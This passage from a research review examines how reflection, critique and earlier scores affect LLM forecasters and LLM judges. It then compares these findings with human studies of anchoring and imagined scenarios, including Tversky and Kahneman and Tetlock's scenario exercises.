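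The fictional setting is a likely cause of the loss in accuracy, since a script invites invented detail, but the prompts also differ in other ways. The direct prompt tells the model to start from base rates, list the strongest arguments for a higher and a lower estimate, and "Double-check whether your prediction makes sense". The script prompt has none of these instructions and limits the script to 150 words. It also describes the forecasters' models as never wrong, even though the task calls for expressing uncertainty. Any of these differences could have caused the loss, and the better prompt is the one that includes a reflection step.

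Lu's calibration results show that the script did not hurt every model by making it overconfident. Overconfidence would have moved forecasts towards 0% and 100%, but the two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened roughly 80% of the time. Separately testing a script with room for reasoning and a direct prompt with a 150-word limit would show how much of the damage comes from the fictional framing.

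### Reflection after the outcome is known

*ForecastCompass* tests a version of Reflexion in which the model writes lessons from its past forecasts after each week's questions resolve. The model then receives the relevant lessons when it forecasts later questions.

With GPT-5-mini on Prophet Arena, a collection of live forecasting questions, the lessons left the average Brier score at 0.150 over four weeks. The average calibration error fell from 0.114 to 0.086. This could mean that the model learned to state more realistic probabilities without learning to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The weekly figures make that reading doubtful:

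| Week | Calibration error without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.127 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the second week. Calibration was slightly worse in the last two weeks, when the model had more lessons to draw on.

Lessons seemed to help more on FutureX, another set of live questions, where GPT-5-mini's Brier score fell from 0.241 to 0.203. The paper's resampling test puts the uncertainty at about 0.03 in either direction, so the gain may be due to chance. Over six further weeks, the scores were 0.227 without lessons and 0.220 with them. These Brier scores sum the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so they can't be compared with the scores from other studies.

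The method *ForecastCompass* is named after did much better with the same kind of feedback. It sorts past questions into categories and keeps, for each one, a list of useful signals and advice on how confident to be. For a question about an app's ranking, a general lesson might be that the app is popular and well reviewed, while the structured memory would include advice to check recent changes in rank and what competitors are doing. With GPT-5-mini on Prophet Arena, the method cut the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.075. The researchers used the first week to choose a setting for the method, but leaving that week out gives almost the same result. Models can evidently use past outcomes to improve their forecasts, though free-form reflections don't seem to capture much of the useful information.

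*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* reports a much smaller test, in which an agent adjusts a statistical forecast of daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route. After each week, the system records how actual sales compared with the forecast. The researchers ran the agent with and without access to these records. With the records, the average error was slightly higher in the second week (13.2% instead of 12.4%) but lower in the third (5.2% instead of 8.0%).

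The useful information in the memory was that sales had exceeded the statistical forecast by 2.5% in the first week and 18.1% in the second, which gave the agent good reason to raise the third week's forecast. A one-line rule that scales each forecast by the previous week's error might have done as well, but the experiment doesn't include one. The comparison covers only one route and two weeks, so the result is more an illustration than a test.

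Models can also use outcomes to rewrite their own prompts. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve on Forecasting* (Kacholia, 2025) tested this with nine models, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model forecast a batch of five or ten Metaculus questions from news summaries. It then received the outcomes, its Brier score, its earlier reasoning and a short explanation of why each question resolved as it did. The model wrote a reflection, which another call used to revise the forecasting prompt for the next batch.

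Kacholia started with a strong prompt from earlier research, to avoid easy gains from fixing a weak one. The models rewrote their prompts up to 18 times over 87 training questions. Kacholia then compared the first and last prompts on 49 other questions and concluded that the models had failed to improve their forecasts through reflection. With so few test questions, Kacholia could have missed a modest improvement, but the result is still disappointing after so much feedback.

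The feedback was richer than what people usually get. Kacholia modelled it on a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal, in which people forecast college football games. Learning the results alone didn't improve their forecasts. Those who also received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, but sometimes became worse at distinguishing winners from losers.

A developer can skip the written reflection and keep whichever prompt scores best. Wilson built an automated optimiser for Metaculus that does this, testing candidate prompts on 112 questions and checking the winners on 230 others. The starting prompt already asked for one scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. Wilson graded each forecast against the Metaculus community's forecast instead of the outcome, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and matching the community exactly scores 38.8.

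The optimiser's two best prompts for GPT-4.1, which rely heavily on arguments between opposing teams, raised its score from 15.0 to 21.5 and 19.7. The better of the two optimised prompts for the smaller GPT-4.1 nano raised its score from −6.4 to 11.7, a gain well outside the margin of error. For DeepSeek-R1, both optimised prompts scored lower than the starting prompt, at 16.3 and 18.1 compared with 20.3, though the margins of error overlap.

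Wilson then gave the GPT-4.1 prompts to other models. The prompts raised the scores of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini but lowered those of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, and matching the community is a different goal from being accurate. Still, a developer who switches models should test the prompt again, because the same instructions may make the new model's forecasts worse.

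## What critique does to language models that judge

An LLM judge has more to check than a forecaster does, because the essay, program or answer it grades already exists. A second look may reveal something the first missed.

In a typical reflective loop, the judge gives a score and a short rationale, a critic looks for flaws in them, and the judge reads the critique and scores again. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, uses the term "meta-judge" for a model that assesses another judge's verdict and can revise it.

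Suppose a judge gives a summary 3.5 out of 5 because it thinks the summary leaves out an important date, and the critic then finds the date in the summary's second paragraph. The new score should be higher. But the judge's context now also contains the old score, and perhaps an instruction to look for faults, and both can affect the new score even though neither is evidence about the date.

### Asking a judge for faults

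Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of a programming task and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each task came with one correct program and one buggy one. The simplest prompt asked for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. These are GPT-4o's error rates on HumanEval:

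| Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Yes or no, then explain | 58.5% | 0% |
| Yes or no, then explain and fix | 73.2% | 0% |

GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs with the first prompt and 120 with the third, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero. Its overall accuracy fell from about 86% to 63%. With the longer third prompt, it rejected about 19 more correct programs for each extra bug it caught, which might be acceptable for pacemaker software but not for most code. If only one program in ten were buggy, it would reject about 170 more correct programs per extra bug caught, though both ratios are very rough because they are based on only four bugs.

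All three prompts had the model give its verdict first, so the written explanation can't have led GPT-4o to its answer. The request for an explanation alone made the model stricter. The third prompt asks for extra work only after a "no", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer. That wouldn't explain the effect of the second prompt, which asks for an explanation either way. With it, GPT-4o still rejected more than twice as many correct programs as with the first.

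Other models changed less. With the longest prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 25.6% to 34.1%. Mistral Small became more lenient when it had to explain its judgments, rejecting fewer correct programs and accepting 14.6% of the buggy ones, up from 6.7%.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half, the models claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that could prove the claim wrong. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that was not in the task. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that models make fewer false rejections when they first list what the code must do and then check each item, presumably because this ties the search for faults to the actual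 requirements.

### An earlier score in the context

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score affects a new one. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models scored these answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

The judges scored each answer with three versions of the prompt, and the answer was the same in all three. The first version contained only the task, the answer and the criteria. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. Each judge scored every version 100 times at each of four temperatures, which produced 185,271 valid scores from 192,000 attempts.

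The table compares the third version with the first:

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
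| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave significantly lower scores when they saw the random prior score, though for two of them the interval only just excludes zero. The two increases in pass rate could be due to chance. Averaged over the judges, the effect was about −0.05 for code review and around −0.3 for each of the other three task types. The large number of calls makes the averages precise for these 20 answers, but 20 answers are a small sample of what a judge might have to grade.

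The size of the prior score didn't always matter. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without the extra information and 4.36 with it, and the second average was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. In classic experiments on anchoring in people, a higher number leads to a higher estimate. Here GPT-4.1 may have reacted to the sign that someone had already rejected the answer, rather than to the number. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

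The prior score can't explain the whole drop. On the creative writing task, describing the answer as a revision lowered the average from 5.00 to 4.80 even when no prior score was shown. The version with the score also added an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on the summarisation task. In one, they told the model to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

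| Prompt | Average without prior score | Average with prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither step-by-step analysis nor a warning removed the effect. Step-by-step analysis widened the gap by raising only the score given without the extra information. With the warning, GPT-4.1 still gave lower scores when it saw a prior score, but whether that prior score was high or low no longer mattered. The warning also raised scores overall, enough to bring the model's average with a prior score just above the pass mark. This test used one model and one text, so it can't establish how well either remedy works in general.

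### Earlier labels in a working system

The researchers also used data from a company system that checks whether messages comply with campaign rules. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had sorted 441 messages into three categories and got 219 right, according to human labels. GPT-4.1 then judged the same messages, with and without seeing an earlier label.

Llama had labelled 222 messages wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.6%) when it didn't see the wrong label, but only 25 (11.3%) when it did, so seeing the label reduced corrections by 48%. Describing the case as a revision, without giving a label, made almost no difference.

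The researchers invented a wrong label for each of the 219 messages that Llama had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 of these messages correctly without seeing the wrong label. When it was shown the wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167 (10.18%), and its accuracy on the 219 messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

The warning worked better here than on the summarisation task. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. But on the messages Llama had got wrong, seeing the label lowered the recovery rate by about seven points despite the warning, and by about 14 points with step-by-step reasoning.

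Hiding Llama's label from GPT-4.1 didn't make it a better judge than Llama. It corrected 48 of Llama's mistakes but mislabeled 52 messages that Llama had labeled correctly, so it got 215 right compared with Llama's 219. With step-by-step reasoning and no label, it would have gotten 231 right, or 52%. A model that judges independently avoids copying earlier mistakes, but it can still make as many new ones.

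### What random scores leave open

The prior scores in the main experiment were unrelated to the quality of the answers and always below the pass mark. The judges couldn't have known this, because the prompt presented the scores as genuine. In an ordinary workflow, a failing score from an earlier reviewer would be a reason to look harder at the work, so a judge that lowers its own score a little isn't necessarily being unreasonable. The experiment shows that earlier scores influence judges, but not how much weight judges should give to an earlier score that does reflect the answer's quality.

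The company data has a similar gap, because GPT-4.1 was shown only wrong labels. Llama's labels were right about half the time, so a system that always passed them on would also pass on 219 correct ones. GPT-4.1 made 23 fewer corrections when it was shown the wrong labels. If showing it the correct labels had led it to get at least 23 more of the other messages right, accuracy over the whole set would have been no worse.

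A judge's own earlier score usually carries some information about the work. Suppose each of two scores equals the true quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of the two scores then has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two scores halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if the errors are identical. A model that reads the same text twice is likely to repeat many of its errors, and seeing its first score could make the second even less independent. Measuring the effect of seeing the first score would require showing model judges their real earlier scores, both high and low, on work that people have also rated.

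### Critique that names a bias

The strongest evidence for critique comes from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on seven biases, with 500 examples of each bias. In most cases the judge had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one that the researchers had made more appealing in some irrelevant way.

The judge first chose an answer without explaining why. In a second call, the same model received the question, the options, its choice and a description of the bias, and reasoned about whether the bias had influenced that choice. In a third call, it received its earlier choice and this analysis, and decided again. The figures below are accuracy before and after the critique, except for position bias, where they are how often the verdict stayed the same when the options were swapped.

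| Bias | What tempts the judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | The wrong answer is longer | 0.940 → 0.986 | 0.950 → 0.958 | 0.764 → 0.916 |
| Position | One answer comes first | 0.874 → 0.918 | 0.800 → 0.782 | 0.837 → 0.878 |
| Bandwagon | Most people supposedly prefer the wrong answer | 0.954 → 0.974 | 0.884 → 0.928 | 0.902 → 0.962 |
| Sentiment | The wrong options sound cheerful | 0.864 → 0.898 | 0.862 → 0.894 | 0.789 → 0.825 |
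| Authority | The wrong answer has fake citations | 0.788 → 0.844 | 0.712 → 0.824 | 0.510 → 0.656 |
| Confidence | The wrong answer sounds certain | 0.990 → 0.994 | 0.924 → 0.962 | 0.928 → 0.962 |
| Formatting | The wrong answer looks like a textbook | 0.976 → 0.984 | 0.952 → 0.972 | 0.912 → 0.956 |

Critique helped in 20 of the 21 cases, and the one loss was under two points. The average gain was 4.6 points. The largest gain was Gemma's on verbosity, where critique raised its correct choices from 382 to 458 out of 500. These results are much better than most from self-critique on maths and general knowledge.

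Yin and colleagues argue that bias differs from a reasoning error because the model already knows enough to judge fairly and only needs a reminder. The wording of the prompts probably helped too. The critic had to find "clear, specific evidence" before reporting a bias and count ambiguous cases as unbiased. The final prompt told the judge to treat the analysis as a reference and use its own judgment. These instructions put much less pressure on the model to change a correct verdict than a prompt that asks for problems.

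The earlier verdict stayed in the context throughout, as in the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues. But this verdict was the judge's own, was usually right, and came with an analysis of why it might be wrong. The study doesn't include a version that hides the verdict in the final step, so we can't tell whether the judges would have corrected more mistakes without it.

The main weakness is that the bias always favoured the wrong answer. In the verbosity test, the correct option was only a final number, while the wrong one was a full worked solution. A judge that always picked the shorter option would have scored 100%. Some of the gain could therefore come from a preference for shorter answers, which would lead to wrong judgments wherever the longer answer is better. Yin and colleagues don't report results on ordinary comparisons, where the harm rate might be higher.

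### Does the critic need to know the bias?

A user who doesn't know which bias to expect can't name it in the prompt. Yin and colleagues therefore tried two other critiques. In a generic one, they asked Claude whether "any systematic bias" had affected the judgment, and in another they described all seven biases without saying which applied. They concluded that a general critique is nearly as effective as one that names the bias.

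Averaged over the seven tests, the reported gains are less encouraging, at 3.1 points for the named critique, 2.1 for the list of seven and 1.8 for the generic critique. Most of the generic critique's gain came from the tests of position and sentiment bias. On verbosity, it raised accuracy only from 0.940 to 0.948, compared with 0.986 for the named critique. The generic critique also gave the model two extra calls and room to reason, so these can't explain most of the named critique's improvement on verbosity.

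A warning before the first verdict sometimes works better than a critique after it. On authority bias, Claude initially got 106 of the 500 examples wrong. The critique corrected 28 of them and made no correct verdicts wrong. A prompt that warned the model about fake citations in advance corrected 62 and, judging from the accuracy figures, introduced about three new mistakes.

One example suggests why. The question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer said, with some hesitation, that there was no link between the vaccine and autism. The wrong answer cited the paper and said it had documented one. In its critique, Claude recognised that the paper was fraudulent, but concluded that the judge might have chosen the wrong answer for its relevance to the question rather than its citation, so it reported no bias and the wrong verdict stood. Claude's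 task was to decide whether the judge had been biased, but checking whether the answer was true would have been more useful.

Whether the critic's prompt attributed the verdict to Claude or to another model changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Authorship effects were much larger in earlier experiments, but those effects involved a model's own reasoning or written work, while this critic saw only which option the judge had picked.

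### A separately trained critic

The critic can also be a separate, specially trained model. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained one on about 1,670 examples of biased and unbiased verdicts, each with an explanation written by a larger model. The critic checks each verdict for bias. If it finds any, the judge receives the explanation and decides again, and the loop continues until the critic finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

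A critic with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 37 points on verbosity, 10 on bandwagon bias and 8.5 on sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on verbosity rose from 20% to 92%. A simple warning in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on verbosity only from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the critic raised it to 94.0%.

Telling GPT-4o only that its verdict was biased raised its accuracy on verbosity from 71.6% to 76.4%, while giving it the full explanation raised accuracy to 91.2%.

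These tests, too, made the shorter answer correct every time. To see whether a critic had learned to recognise bias or just to prefer short answers, the researchers built another set in which the longer answer was always correct. A critic trained only on yes-or-no labels got every example in this set wrong, while the one trained on explanations still did well. But on two existing benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter critic improved the judges' average accuracy by only one or two points. A 14-billion-parameter critic improved it by 5 to 11 points.

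Newer judges benefit less from such a critic, and it can make them worse. When Yin and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter critic to their three models, it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases involving biases it had not been trained on. It also made all three models less consistent on position bias, which it had been trained on. Gemma's consistency fell from 0.837 to 0.604, while Gemma's own critique raised it to 0.878. An outside critic offers a different view, but its advice may not be worth following if it is weaker than the judge. Yang, Bao and colleagues found that larger judges, such as GPT-4o, more often kept their verdicts after the critic reported a bias.

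### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge can also check its work before it gives a score. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode on and off. The models chose the better of two responses in four categories of RewardBench, a standard test for judges.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Taking the best of several verdicts without reasoning used three times as much computation and raised accuracy by only about one point. The largest improvements were on reasoning problems, from 77% to 96%, and on difficult chat comparisons, from 60% to 79%. Reasoning also made verdicts more consistent when the researchers swapped the order of the responses or added irrelevant details.

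Safety was an exception. Reasoning raised accuracy there from 84% to 88%, but a detailed list of marking criteria without reasoning raised it to 95%. Judging safety requires the policy's definition of a good refusal, and reasoning is a poor substitute for providing that definition. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on safety and difficult chat even with reasoning, which is no better than guessing.

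Reasoning can also make a judge less likely to prefer its own wrong answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models compare their own answers with other models' answers, with the sources unnamed. When its own answer to a maths problem was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answers more often.

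Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced this preference, and models trained for long reasoning showed it least. Those models had received extra training, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause. In both studies, the judge reasoned about the work before scoring it, so there was no earlier verdict to bias its reasoning.

### Solving the task first

A judge that solves a problem before grading answers to it has its own answer to defend. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave judges their own answers as a reference for marking other models' answers. With ordinary step-by-step judging, the judges were too lenient, and the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Comparing each answer with a reference could reduce this leniency, as long as the reference is right.

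On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions themselves. A judge that accepted only answers matching its own would reject one correct answer in ten if it got 90% of the questions right, and half of them if it got 50% right. This assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it is marking. Real judges don't follow their own answers so strictly, and the 50% threshold applies only to this benchmark, but a wrong first answer can still lead a judge to mark a correct answer as wrong.

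### Asking the model to reconsider one thing

A reflection prompt can also direct attention to something the original request discouraged. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business findings that did not establish cause and effect. In one, companies that had adopted AI averaged 15% lower labour costs, but company size and industry could explain the difference.

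When asked for an academic assessment, the models named a specific problem of this kind in 92% to 100% of responses, compared with only 7% to 18% when asked for management advice based on the same finding. Okumura then asked the models to "reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Model | Named a causal problem at first | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.3% | 93.3% |
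| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The models could identify these problems, since they had named them in the academic version. The first request was for something else, usually a recommendation or a way to present one. The reflection prompt worked by changing the task, without having to suggest that the recommendation was wrong.

The recovery was large, but the scoring favoured this prompt because it mentioned causal relationships and the responses scored well for discussing them. Okumura tested only one wording, in Japanese, and did not compare it with a plain request to think again. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the responses, including its own, but its scores matched Okumura's on 90% of a sample of 50.

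More importantly, caution was the right response to all six findings, so a model that doubted every causal claim would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't measure a harm rate. Jin and Chen could measure one because half of their programs were correct. A similar test here would include some findings from well-run randomised trials and check whether the same request led the models to doubt those too.

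## Imagined alternatives and anchoring in human judgment

Psychologists tried instructions like these on people decades before anyone gave them to a language model. They asked car dealers to argue against a price, students to imagine an election result and political experts to picture several futures for a country. Some of these exercises improved judgment and others made it worse. These results don't establish whether the same mechanisms operate in language models.

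### Three accounts of anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The participants then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the arbitrary number.

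Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a more reasonable value and stop too soon. People can also supply the starting point themselves. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product, written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for the first group and from 1 up to 8 for the second. After two multiplications, the first group would have reached 336 and the second only 6. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little.

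People may anchor on their own best guess in the same way when they estimate a range. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but about 30% of the true values fell outside those ranges.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) objected in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that this explanation covers only some anchors. If people adjust until they reach a plausible value, they have no reason to move from an anchor that is already plausible. Yet in an earlier experiment, suggested prices between $65,900 and $83,900, all plausible, had influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900.

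One proposed explanation for anchoring is that anchors affect which facts come to mind. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) illustrates this with the question of whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. To answer it, people test whether the price could be 40,000 marks, which reminds them of Mercedes and BMW. They are still thinking of expensive cars when they then estimate the average price.

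Strack and Mussweiler tested whether the number alone could explain the effect. They asked 32 students about the dimensions of the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. For example, some were asked whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. When the students estimated the same dimension, those given the high anchor answered 1.75 standard deviations above those given the low one. When they estimated a different dimension, such as the gate's width, the gap was only 0.24 standard deviations. A number that simply stuck in the mind should have influenced both estimates, whereas facts about height are little help in judging width. The sample was very small, though, with about eight students in each condition.

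The two accounts imply different effects of thinking harder. If people anchor because they adjust too little, more effort should move them further from the anchor, but if they anchor because they retrieve facts selectively, more effort could turn up more facts that support it. Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger (2000), in *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias*, used the retrieval account to predict that sad people, who tend to think more carefully, would be especially prone to anchoring.

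Epley and Gilovich suggested that the process depends on where the anchor comes from. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may think of 0°C, know that this is too high, and work down. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they reported that participants described adjusting only from anchors they had produced themselves. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), they attributed the error to stopping at the first plausible value. If someone thinks anything from −10°C to −40°C is plausible, working down from 0°C will leave them near −10°C, at the top of their range.

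Simmons and colleagues (2010) found that people also adjust from supplied anchors, but often don't know which way to go. Everyone who starts at 0°C when estimating vodka's freezing point knows to go down. Someone who sees 65 on a wheel before estimating a percentage may think the true value is higher or lower, so with extra effort some people adjust up and others down, and the average hardly changes. On this view, adjustment and selective retrieval can both contribute to anchoring, and supplied anchors don't differ fundamentally from those people generate themselves.

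### How well the accounts have held up

The anchoring effect is easy to reproduce, but proposed explanations for it have failed tests. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) cite failed tests of selective retrieval and consider that account falsified. They then tested the adjustment model. If adjusting away from the anchor takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to it. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect. The researchers would discard the current version of the model, but they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

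Their first study is a weaker test than it seems. The 180 participants estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a value twice or half the true one, and the high anchors raised estimates by 1,567 kilometres on average. Half the participants had about two minutes for 30 rivers. Most answered only 12 to 17, in a median of 124 seconds, while the other half answered nearly all 30 in a median of 266 seconds. Both groups therefore spent roughly nine seconds on each river, and they reported feeling about equally rushed.

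In the second and third studies, anchoring was inconsistent or absent, so there was little anchoring for time pressure to change. The fourth study, which limited the time for each question, is the most informative because it found clear anchoring but no effect of the time limit.

Warnings also have a poor record. Mussweiler and colleagues report that earlier researchers warned people that an anchor might distort their estimates, and in which direction, without reducing the effect. In a 2005 study of 48 participants, Epley and Gilovich had more success with warnings about anchors that people generated themselves. Norris (2019) repeated that study with three groups of about 200 people each and found no consistent benefit. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat parts of the 2006 paper. One, which also tested the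 effect of a warning, failed, and the other had mixed results.

### Why imagined events seem more likely

Imagining an event can make it seem more probable. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked people to imagine the result of the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

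Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that to explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true. The assumption affects which evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and some of this effect remains when they go back to judging whether the outcome will happen.

Tversky and Kahneman offer a simpler reason, which is that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people estimated how many different committees could be formed from a group of ten. Small committees are easier to picture, so the median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 in both cases, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight.

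A detailed story can also mislead because each required step makes the whole story less likely, and people tend to underestimate how quickly the chances fall. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which participants could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of this is $0.9^7$, or about 48%, yet most people preferred it to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance. A premortem that traces seven plausible steps to an event has the same weakness, although the event might also happen another way.

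Mussweiler and colleagues compared the effects of one-sided explanations and an anchor. They asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and how likely it was that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Each student first said whether the probability was higher or lower than an anchor of either 20% or 80%, which the researchers presented as a random number. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, others three reasons why it would not, and the rest listed none. The table shows their estimates as standard deviations above or below the average for each question.

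| Reasons listed | After an anchor of 80% | After an anchor of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Three in favour | +0.89 | +0.12 |
| None | +0.37 | −0.39 |
| Three against | −0.26 | −0.67 |

The two anchors moved estimates apart by about 0.65 standard deviations on average, while listing reasons for or against moved them apart by 0.97. The groups, of about ten students each, were too small to show which effect is larger. But coming up with three reasons clearly changed the students' estimates, even though they received no new information. Even students who had just considered 80%, and presumably already had favourable facts in mind, gave higher estimates after listing more of them.

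### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Some consultants recommend imagining many different futures to correct overconfidence. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts explored scenarios for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, including the events that could lead to each. According to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

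This can happen without any single number looking absurd. Here is an invented expert whose total matches Tetlock's average:

| Canada's future | Before | After imagining each one |
|---|---|---|
| Stays together | 75% | 68% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 18% | 50% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 7% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 158% |

Only one of these futures can happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. An expert who has just worked out how Quebec might leave may find 50% reasonable, then find 40% reasonable after working out how the other provinces might follow. Imagining how each future could happen raises the expert's estimate for it, and nothing makes the expert lower the other estimates to compensate.

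Canada stayed together. Adding the squared errors for the three futures gives 0.10 before the exercise and 0.51 after it. Part of that increase would have happened whatever Canada did. If the probabilities for $k$ exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility add up to $1+x$, subtracting $x/k$ from each lowers the total squared error by

$$\frac{x^2}{k}$$

no matter which outcome occurs. For this expert the saving is $0.58^2/3$, or about 0.11. But the corrected forecast would still have an error of 0.40, four times the original. Making the numbers add up doesn't undo the shift towards futures that never happened.

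Econlib reports that Tetlock's experts raised their probabilities for events that did not occur. That part of the evidence depends on how history turned out. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by little more than one percentage point. If they had approved it, taking a break-up of Canada more seriously might have looked wise. Probabilities that total 158% would have been wrong in either case, because they should add up to 100%.

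Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", experts who interpret events through one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and hold their views more tentatively. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that they became less accurate in the scenario exercises, while the hedgehogs' scores stayed the same. The hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories, whereas the foxes gave too much weight to unlikely ones. Econlib adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. Perhaps they knew enough to make almost any scenario seem believable.

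A forecaster who gives one probability for a yes-or-no question can't make the adding-up error, because the probability of "no" is whatever remains. But imagining only a "yes" outcome can still push that number too high.

### Arguing against a first impression

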